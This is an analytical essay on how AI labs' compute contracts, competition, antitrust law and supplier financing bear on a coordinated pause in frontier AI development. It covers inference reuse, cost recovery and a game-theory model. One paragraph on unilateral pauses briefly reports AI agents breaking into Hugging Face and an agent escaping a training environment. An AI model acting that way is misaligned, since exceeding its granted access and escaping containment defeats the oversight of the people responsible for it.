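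Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000), which bears more directly on pace, argues that fossil fuels persist because power plants, suppliers, lenders, habits and public institutions developed together and now support one another, so cleaner technologies struggle even where they make economic sense. Long data-center leases and loans secured on compute contracts similarly give outside parties a stake in AI, and those parties may gain political influence. AI equipment creates weaker lock-in than a coal plant, which can run for forty years. AI chips lose much of their value within several years, and Anthropic's leases on computing equipment last only five. The buildings and power lines will outlast many generations of chips, but keeping the buildings filled requires new orders, which a lab can decline to place.

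## The case that labs could slow down and still use what they bought

A lab that stops training larger models could still use its chips to serve more customers or run safety research, or it could rent the capacity to someone else. No published term of Anthropic's contracts obliges the company to train anything. The closest thing to such an obligation is a commitment to run Claude on Trainium chips for the next decade, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions in Anthropic's announcement of its Amazon deal. Serving existing models would satisfy that commitment. The full text of many contracts is secret, but a cloud company that collects a fixed minimum has little reason to care what its chips are used for.

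Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has supplied much of the evidence for this view without arguing for a pause. In a May 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, he said that Anthropic uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips interchangeably for model development, internal work and customers, and can move capacity between those uses at fairly short notice.

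### Turning a training cluster into an inference cluster

Training and inference place different demands on hardware. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, thousands of chips each process part of a batch and must combine their results before the next step can begin. A fast network therefore has to link the whole cluster. Training also takes more memory than running the finished model. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari et al., 2020) counts 16 bytes for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, under a common training method. A finished model can run on about one byte per parameter, plus working memory for each conversation. A model with a trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 200 Nvidia H100 chips in training, but 13 could hold it for inference.

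During inference, a model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips must read its parameters from memory for every token. Speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which is how fast data moves between memory and processor, and on delays in the network between chips. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models these limits together with arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI's summary, network delay is a critical bottleneck, and speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth would make a typical model about 26 percent faster.

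A training cluster can therefore run inference fairly well. Its operator divides it into small groups of chips, runs a copy of the model on each, and leaves much of the cluster-wide network unused. The lab still pays for that network, so the converted cluster costs more than a site built for inference. Converting inference sites to training is harder because small, scattered sites lack the connections to train one large model. But a converted training cluster keeps its connections, so the lab could return it to training whenever it chose to end the pause.

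The type of chip matters less than it once did. Nvidia's GPUs handle both pretraining and inference, and so do Google's recent TPUs, which Converge Digest describes as units of 64 chips that join into pods of up to 9,216. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, identify Trainium's advantage as its low cost per unit of memory bandwidth, which suits it to producing tokens. Epoch AI estimates that one generation of Trainium made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025.

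Newer chips are even better suited to inference. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) proposes a measure that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) uses that measure and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew almost twice as fast as raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. If that continues, chips delivered in the later years of the contracts will be better suited to serving customers than the labs' current ones.

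Software and location still limit the switch. Anthropic spent years writing software to use all three chip families, and Rao said a year or two earlier it would have struggled to absorb a sudden delivery of mixed chips. A lab with less practice would lose more time and capacity. A remote site can serve most users, since a signal crosses a continent in a few hundredths of a second while an answer takes seconds, but some customers need their data to stay in their own region. Anthropic's deal with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe, and a training campus in Indiana could not replace all of it.

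### How labs divide their compute

How much capacity a pause would free depends on how much a lab uses to build models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers.

Press accounts of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 conflict. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion as the total for all purposes, while Herrera and Kahn report $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research and development alone. A chart in R&D World gives $9.74 billion as Anthropic's entire research and development spending, which would include researchers' pay, so Herrera and Kahn seem to have described the whole research budget as compute.

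Herrera and Kahn also report that serving customers cost $2.4 billion. That leaves about $6.5 billion of the $8.945 billion total for research, training and the staff's own use of Claude, which fits Downing's finding that less than a third of the compute went to customers. The split is approximate because the cost of serving customers can include things other than compute, and a company may record the cost of free users elsewhere. The table adds Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs that published their accounts when they went public.

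| Lab and period | Research and training compute | Compute for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6.5bn | about $2.4bn | 73% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

Labs use only a small part of their research compute for the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts these runs at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the labs never released. If Anthropic's share was in the same range, its final runs cost between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion in the first half of 2026.

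A lab could stop runs of that size without paying for much idle compute. But its researchers would keep finding better methods, so the next model might be more capable than if the lab had trained it before the pause. A stricter pause that also stopped large experiments would free several times as much compute, and the lab would have to find other uses for it.

### When idle compute pays for itself

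During a compute shortage, the recoverable share can exceed one, meaning that a lab gets back more than the idled compute costs. In May 2026, according to Rao, Anthropic was short of compute for every purpose. It reserved a minimum amount for model development even when this made it harder to serve customers, and the compute its own employees used could have brought in billions of dollars of revenue. Customers would have paid to use any chips it took away from training.

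In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion directly on serving customers, which is about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. If the capacity freed by a slowdown earned revenue at the same rate, customers would need to use only 15 percent of it to cover its full cost. The rate would probably be lower, since the lab might have to cut prices to attract that much additional business. At $3 of revenue per dollar, customers would need to use a third of the freed capacity.

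A lab that rents extra capacity at short notice can recover money without finding new customers, because it can stop renting and serve existing customers with the compute it had used for research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, and short-term compute made up about half of that, at $5.0 billion. Anthropic could in principle have replaced those rentals with the same amount of long-term capacity from research, worth $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion at Cape Fear Advisors' prices. It would have saved roughly $2 to $4 for every dollar of research compute it gave up. Under those conditions, the long contracts would add nothing to the cost of a pause, although the lab would still lose whatever its next models would have earned.

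Weak demand reverses this result. Suppose a lab slows down and frees up $20 billion of compute. It uses a tenth of that compute to serve customers, earning $2 per dollar of compute, and sublets the rest for 30 cents on the dollar. It gets back $4 billion from customers and $5.4 billion from subletting, for a total of $9.4 billion, so the recoverable share is 0.47.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a compute shortage, especially for the long tasks that AI agents perform, and higher prices for the best models. But EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in the cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30 percent in October as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue. Labs will also have much more capacity to fill. Anthropic's compute commitments for the year from October 2026 total $70.7 billion, while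 its third-quarter compute spending was about $40 billion at an annual rate. A paused lab would have to find uses for both its new and existing chips with models that had stopped improving.

### Who has resold compute

SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic that it could have used for its own models. It was training one of them, Grok 5, when the contract began, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that SpaceX overhauled its business model to rent out capacity. However, SpaceX never stopped training, and it did not need a landlord's consent because it runs its own data centers.

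Cloud companies also resell capacity they rent. In June 2025, Reuters reported that CoreWeave would supply Nvidia chips to Google, which would resell the capacity to OpenAI. That November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was looking at ways to sell compute directly to other companies. Demand for compute was strong in both cases, and neither seller was trying to sell a large idle cluster quickly.

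Nvidia chips would probably be the easiest to sublet, because most possible tenants already have software for them. Trainium chips would be harder to sublet. They are in Amazon's data centers, and Amazon rents the same kind to its own customers, so the lab would be competing with its supplier.

### Whether resale would help rivals train

Subletting may just move the training to another company. Anthropic was the tenant in the SpaceX deal, and OpenAI was the final customer in the arrangement between CoreWeave and Google. Other tenants exist, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. But rival labs are the most likely to want very large clusters and to pay the most for them.

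A clause that limited the tenant to inference would not prevent this, because a lab that moves inference onto rented chips can use its other chips for more training. Rao said the SpaceX capacity would help Anthropic serve consumers and individual professionals, which is inference work. Such a restriction achieves less when a lab can easily switch its chips between jobs.

Reselling chips to rivals leaves the rivals roughly where they would have been if the lab had never signed its contract, because they could have rented the same chips. Leaving the chips idle would keep them out of rivals' hands, but the lab would lose the resale income. A lab that wants less frontier training across the whole industry should therefore count only what it can recover from its own customers and from tenants outside frontier AI. If that lowers the recoverable share from 0.8 to 0.3, the contract adds $14 billion,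 rather than $4 billion, to the cost of taking $20 billion of compute off frontier training.

### How long old models would keep earning

Rivals would steadily overtake the models a paused lab was selling. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $30 billion by the end of March, and Rao credited better models and the products built on them. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly, which would push down the price of what a paused lab sells. In October, the leading open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, a lab that paused for a year would fall behind models that anyone can download for free, at least in that field.

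If the earnings from reused chips halved every six months, a recoverable share of 1.2 would fall to 0.3 after a year and average about 0.65 over that year. The case for reuse is therefore much stronger for a pause of a few months than for an open-ended one. A lab could slow the decline by making its existing models cheaper to run, but some of those improvements would also make its next models cheaper to train.

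### When inference is also AI research

Inference and training are hardest to tell apart in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the behavior that scores well is strengthened. Rao described it as basically inference in a sandbox with a way of scoring the results. A lab could therefore assign most of its chips to inference and still be training a stronger model.

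Inference also helps researchers when they are not training models. Rao said that Claude Code writes more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, and that Anthropic gives up revenue to keep its models available to staff because the models help build the next generation. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. A lab that ran such agents on its training clusters during a pause might find better training methods faster than it did before the pause.

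The same agents could work on safety instead. That work brings in no revenue, so the lab would bear the full cost of the compute. Some of the results might also make models more capable, so a pause agreement would have to specify which research projects may use the chips. An inspector would need to see what the agents were working on as well as how many chips were training models.

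## The case that rivalry, rather than contracts, prevents a slowdown

A lab could recover the full cost of its idle compute and still refuse to stop, because its rivals would overtake it. People who hold this view think the contracts result from the race, which would continue even if every contract were cancelled. Labs compete to train the best model, so they also compete for chips, and they sign long contracts partly to stop rivals from taking the capacity.

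Events in 2023 give this view some support. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab stopped, although OpenAI and Anthropic owed far less then than they do now. But the labs also had reasons other than rivalry to refuse. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. The episode suggests that labs will refuse to pause even without huge contracts, but it doesn't show how much the contracts add to that reluctance now that the labs are more worried.

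### What the labs have asked for

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and they would need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic does not promise to pause alone, and Favaro and Clark write that a unilateral pause “accomplishes much less” because it would mainly change which lab was in front.

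Within days, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask for a slowdown itself, and their signatures do not commit their employers. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum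 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei's September plan separates what one lab can do alone from what requires its rivals' cooperation. Anthropic committed to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Limits on the rate of progress would need coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide. Neither company promised to slow to a particular pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. It also called stopping or pausing AI development “both infeasible and undesirable”, which is less favorable to a pause than Anthropic's position in June.

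On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

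They suggest measuring perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, before the later stages of training. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's scores would help competitors see where the company stood.

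Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning if they used it as a limit. Sharing data and working on measures do not commit Anthropic to any particular limit.

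### The prisoner's dilemma

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The table below gives an invented example with two labs. The payoffs are in billions of dollars, with Lab A's first, and include each lab's profits and the value it places on lower risk. The example assumes for now that both labs pay only for the compute they use.

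| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 60, 60 | 10, 80 |
| **Lab A continues** | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 80 by continuing and 60 by pausing. If Lab B continues, Lab A gets 30 by continuing and 10 by pausing. Lab A therefore gains 20 by continuing in either case, and so does Lab B. Both labs continue and get 30 each, although they would get 60 each if both paused.

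If each lab has the contract from the earlier example, pausing becomes $12 billion more expensive. A joint pause is then worth 48 to each lab, and pausing alone is worth −2. The payoffs from continuing stay the same because a lab that continues uses the chips it is paying for. Each lab now prefers to continue by 32 instead of 20, but it would have continued without the contract, so with these numbers rivalry explains the whole outcome. Both labs would still prefer a joint pause, worth 48 to each, to a race, worth 30.

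With other numbers, the contracts matter more. A lab that was very afraid of its next model might value pausing alone at 35. Without a contract it would pause, because 35 is more than the 30 it gets from racing. With the contract, pausing alone would be worth only 23, so it would keep racing.

Contracts can also break an agreement that would otherwise hold. Suppose inspections and penalties reduce the payoff from cheating on a joint pause from 80 to 55. A lab without a contract would keep to the agreement, since doing so pays 60. A lab with a contract would get only 48 from keeping to the agreement, so it would do better by cheating. This case matches Anthropic's statement that it expects to slow down if others verifiably do. If that statement is true, its contracts mean that an agreement needs tougher inspections or penalties to hold. If the contracts added more than $30 billion to the cost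 of pausing, both labs would prefer the race to a joint pause, and even perfect enforcement would not make an agreement attractive.

Labs also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose they choose again each year, and one year of cheating ends the agreement permanently. Let R be the yearly payoff from a joint pause, D the payoff from cheating and N the payoff from the race. A lab that cheats gets D once and N in every later year. If it gives next year's payoff a weight of w relative to this year's, it will keep the agreement when

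w ≥ (D − R) / (D − N).

In the original table, the required weight on later years is (80 − 60) / (80 − 30), or 0.4. With the contracts, R falls from 60 to 48 and the required weight rises to 0.64, so only a more patient lab would cooperate. A lab that expected one year's lead to decide the race would give later years very little weight, because its rivals would have no chance to punish it. Labs that believe AI will soon improve itself may come close to expecting this.

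Labs have slowed down alone, but only briefly. OpenAI paused training in July after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, and it said the pause came “at a real competitive cost”. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, as Parekh reports. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to object to a short delay. But Amodei wants the law to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days. This suggests that Anthropic would accept a much longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too.

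The table also treats the two labs as equals, but a joint pause would probably benefit the leader more by preserving its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (Fudan University, 2026) makes a similar point about the June essay, which appeared days after Anthropic confidentially filed for a share sale. The timing doesn't prove anything about motives, but a lab in third place has good reason to ask for better terms than a lab in first.

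### What coordination does to the compute bills

A joint pause lets each lab keep customers it would have lost by pausing alone, but it also lowers the resale value of idle compute, which cost each lab $6 billion in the earlier example.

Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of which effect is larger. It takes in about $68 billion a year and spends about 15 cents of each dollar on serving customers, so coordination would make up for the $6 billion if it kept just over a tenth of a year's revenue from going to rivals. A lab that paused alone for a year could easily lose more than a tenth of its revenue. Coordination therefore probably makes a long pause cheaper overall, even though it makes the idle chips worth less. It would save less in a pause of a few weeks, because few customers would leave even a lab that paused alone.

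The fall in resale prices depends on how much compute the agreement frees. Suppose the members use 40 percent of the world's AI compute and free half of that. All other users would have to use a third more compute to absorb it. The members' own customers could take some of the spare capacity, especially during a shortage, but rental prices would probably still fall sharply.

A lab that had refused to join the agreement could also rent the members' idle clusters at a discount and use them to catch up, which is the outcome Favaro and Clark fear when they warn about the least cautious developers. Members could refuse to rent to such labs, but they would then recover even less of their spending. An agreement that leaves out a well-funded lab is therefore weaker, and costs its members more, than one that includes it.

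The type of limit matters as much as the number of members. A cap on perplexity restricts pretraining but lets labs use their chips for reinforcement learning and serving customers, so it might idle very little compute. It would also slow progress less than a full pause. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the leading labs' models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, particularly once a cap had pushed labs to put more effort into the later stages of training.

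Very long slowdowns would outlast most of the contracts. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Microsoft and Amazon all end by 2036. A lab that joined an agreement to delay that long could let its old contracts expire and sign smaller ones, so the payments would add to the cost of the transition but wouldn't permanently prevent a slowdown.

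### Who would pay for idle contracts

No published proposal appears to specify who would pay for compute left idle by a joint pause. Favaro and Clark discuss how to start, verify and end a pause, but they do not mention compute contracts. Altman and Brockman even leave open who would check that labs obeyed the limits. By default, each lab would keep paying for its own compute.

An agreement to pause would cost some labs more than others. Google trains its own frontier models and also sells capacity to Anthropic. If both companies paused, Anthropic would still owe Google minimum payments for chips that the agreement had idled. A lab with more flexible contracts would lose less and could push for a longer pause than its rivals could afford.

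Labs in a joint pause could share the losses through a common fund, or suppliers could agree to deliver later. A government could also pay, as the United States does when it rents farmland to keep it out of production. Any of these would make a joint pause more attractive to the labs with the largest bills. But promising compensation in advance would encourage labs to sign more contracts, since someone else would bear part of the cost if they had to stop.

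### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that agreed to pause together might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to delay better products closely resembles one. A June 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

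Older cases show why a good motive may not be enough to defend an agreement among competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because the law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. Labs that defended a pause by saying that the race was dangerous would make a similar argument.

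In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026), the plaintiffs claim that the agreement harmed paying subscribers. They still have to prove that an agreement existed, but private plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses, which gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious.

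A separate article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbors for safety cooperation, or copy the antitrust exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. These remedies fit shared test results and incident reports better than a pause, because the cybersecurity exemption covers exchanges of information and a pause is a promise to produce less.

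The labs have asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as “moat-digging”, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Constantin notes that the labs have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a broadly similar agreement, which limited how far they would develop technology for cleaning diesel exhaust.

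Labs may not need a waiver for everything they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Each lab could also adopt the same published limit on its own, as Pachocki's proposal allows. American law generally lets companies make the same choice independently, even when each expects the others to follow. But labs could easily abandon such limits, and the more closely they coordinated their announcements, the more easily a plaintiff could argue that they had an agreement.

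Legislation avoids both problems. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a new rule, and a lab that slows down because a statute requires it has not made an agreement with anyone. The statute would also bind domestic rivals, which a voluntary limit could not do. Amodei proposed legislation in November, though it would not bind labs abroad.

A law or waiver that allowed labs to pause together might not let them renegotiate their compute contracts together. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly asked Amazon or Microsoft to postpone payments, they would be two large customers combining against their suppliers, which raises a separate antitrust problem. Unless the law or waiver also covered those talks, each lab would have to renegotiate its contracts on its own.

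## The case that the financing will fail first

An agreement among the labs would matter little if they ran out of money before signing it, and some critics of the AI boom expect roughly that. They argue that suppliers give money to the labs, which spend it on the suppliers' chips and cloud services, and that investors mistake the resulting sales for demand from the wider economy. This is usually called circular financing. The critics expect that when investors stop adding money, the labs will have to cut their orders, and AI development will slow whether or not anyone decides it should.

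Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, wrote in November 2025 that suppliers were funding almost all of the customers for AI hardware and that true end demand was very small. In June 2026 the technology writer Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI spent $34 billion that year and had revenue of $13.07 billion. Nearly half of the spending went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. Only about 9 percent of revenue came from Microsoft and SoftBank, so these investors supported OpenAI mainly with capital rather than by buying its products.

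Augment reports that Zitron has also argued that Anthropic's first projected operating profit came more from favorable accounting for compute than from lasting margins. Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter of 2026 but returned to a loss in the third. These critics write mainly about what investors could lose. The claim that a crash would slow the labs before anyone had to decide to slow them for safety is an inference from the critics' work, and it holds only if the financing fails soon.

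The argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) shows that Amazon promised $50 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in early 2026, and Nvidia, which had earlier planned to invest far more, put in $30 billion. Two suppliers thus accounted for about two-thirds of the round. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55 percent of its revenue a year later. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Some of that money came from suppliers too, but with so much unspent, Anthropic does not depend on them from month to month.

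### The suppliers' defense

Suppliers reply that the demand comes from outside the circle. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said in the company's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) that the need for AI compute was growing “at an extraordinary pace” and that capital was available to finance it. Won Kim, who runs corporate development at Broadcom, said in an Apollo release (2026) that demand was growing faster than traditional capital markets could accommodate. If so, suppliers are filling a financing gap that banks have left.

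They also defend investing in customers as ordinary business, since carmakers lend to car buyers and aircraft makers help airlines finance planes. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia denied that it relied on vendor financing to increase its sales and said the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia.

Broadcom and Nvidia profit when labs buy chips, so their confidence proves little by itself. Anthropic's sales are better evidence. When Anthropic announced its April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom, more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year on its models, twice as many as two months earlier. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) found that Anthropic pays cloud companies a fee on nearly half of its sales. Anthropic still contracts directly with the customers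 who come through those companies. Most of the money from its sales does not appear to originate with its suppliers.

Real demand can still be too small. If customers would pay for $100 billion of compute a year and the industry had built $200 billion worth, prices would collapse even without any circular financing.

### One turn of the circle

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in a lab. Over the next year the lab spends that money on the company's cloud services, along with $5 billion from its own customers. The cloud company reports $15 billion of revenue, two-thirds of which began as its own cash. If the services cost $9 billion to provide, it also reports a profit of $6 billion. But its cash has changed by

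15 − (10 + 9) = −4,

so it has $4 billion less than when it started, plus shares that cost it $10 billion.

If the lab keeps growing and the shares double in value, the company gains $16 billion. If growth stops and the shares fall to $2 billion, the company loses $2 billion, because the $8 billion loss on the shares exceeds the $6 billion profit.

The supplier's shareholders bear that loss first, and they may lose much more than $2 billion. If the stock market values the supplier at 25 times its profit, the $6 billion in profit added $150 billion to its market value, most of which could disappear along with the lab's orders. If the supplier had also borrowed to build data centers for the larger order it expected next year, its lenders would depend on it to find another tenant.

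The share of a lab's payments that comes from the supplier is a rough measure of how circular a deal is. In the example, that share is two-thirds. If it were 5 percent, the supplier would lose a little on its investment should the lab fail, but almost all of its past revenue would have come from real customers.

### AMD's warrant to OpenAI

AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for shares instead of cash. The warrant, issued in October 2025, lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each until October 2030, according to Filings Digest (2026). All 160 million shares would cost $1.6 million and amount to about a tenth of the company.

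OpenAI has to earn the right to buy the shares, one tranche at a time. AMD says the first tranche vests when the first gigawatt of AMD chips goes into service. The others vest as purchases rise toward six gigawatts. Vesting also depends on AMD's share price. MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake* reports that one tranche requires a price of $600. AMD closed at $164.67 on the last trading day before the announcement.

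At that closing price the full 160 million shares would have been worth $26 billion. At $600 they would be worth $96 billion, which is more than the estimated $90 billion of chips that OpenAI would have to buy. OpenAI could sell the shares to pay for the chips. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, since each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. American accounting rules treat shares that a company gives a customer as a discount, so the warrant also reduces the revenue AMD reports.

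Large orders raise AMD's share price, and a higher share price helps OpenAI pay for more orders. But if AI stocks fell, AMD would miss its price targets and OpenAI would lose this source of money just as other investors became more cautious.

AMD made a similar offer to Meta in February 2026. Boardroom Alpha quotes a filing in which Meta agreed to a binding purchase of the first gigawatt in return for a warrant on 160 million AMD shares. Meta can pay for chips out of its advertising profits, so AMD was evidently not offering warrants only to customers that could not otherwise buy. The warrants look more like a steep discount from a company trying to win business from Nvidia.

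The warrant nevertheless makes a pause more expensive for OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped buying AMD chips, it would forfeit the tranches it had not yet earned. It pays only a cent per share, so it would lose nearly the full value of those shares. At $300 a share, forfeiting 10 million shares would cost it $3 billion.

### How Amazon and Google fund Anthropic

Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic are closer to the example of the cloud company. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of new Anthropic shares, and in April Amazon bought about $5 billion. Both offered more later, on conditions that Zinner describes. Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more through 2030 if its revenue over the past twelve months meets certain targets and its compute agreements with other companies meet further conditions. Amazon's additional $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion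 as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

If Anthropic drew all of this investment, the two companies would have put in $50 billion under these agreements, or 22 percent of the $231.3 billion in minimum payments that Anthropic owes them. The $15 billion they have already put in covers about 6 percent. At least three-quarters of the money for these two contracts has to come from customers or other investors. Amazon's dealings with OpenAI are more circular, since its $50 billion investment equals 36 percent of OpenAI's $138 billion commitment.

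Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver capacity. Amazon and Google therefore have to build first and bear the risk that Anthropic cannot pay when the data centers are ready.

They could lose even more on their shares. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic investment at $238.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If that value fell by half, Amazon would lose more than the $110 billion contract is worth. Much of this would be a paper loss, because Amazon had paid only about $13 billion for its investments by April. The valuation is also uncertain, since Anthropic valued the convertible notes that make up most of the investment at $15.7 billion less than Amazon did on the same day.

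These investments give the cloud companies little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that normally carries no votes. Amazon and Google therefore can't vote for faster scaling, but the conditions on their funding could still discourage a slowdown. Google can defer some of its money if revenue misses the targets. Amazon's condition is less clear. Zinner describes milestones that Anthropic has to meet, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says the money becomes available as Amazon delivers capacity. If the second account is right, Anthropic could pause training and still receive the money as long as the chips arrived. Rijo found that Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity figures are blacked out in the published contracts.

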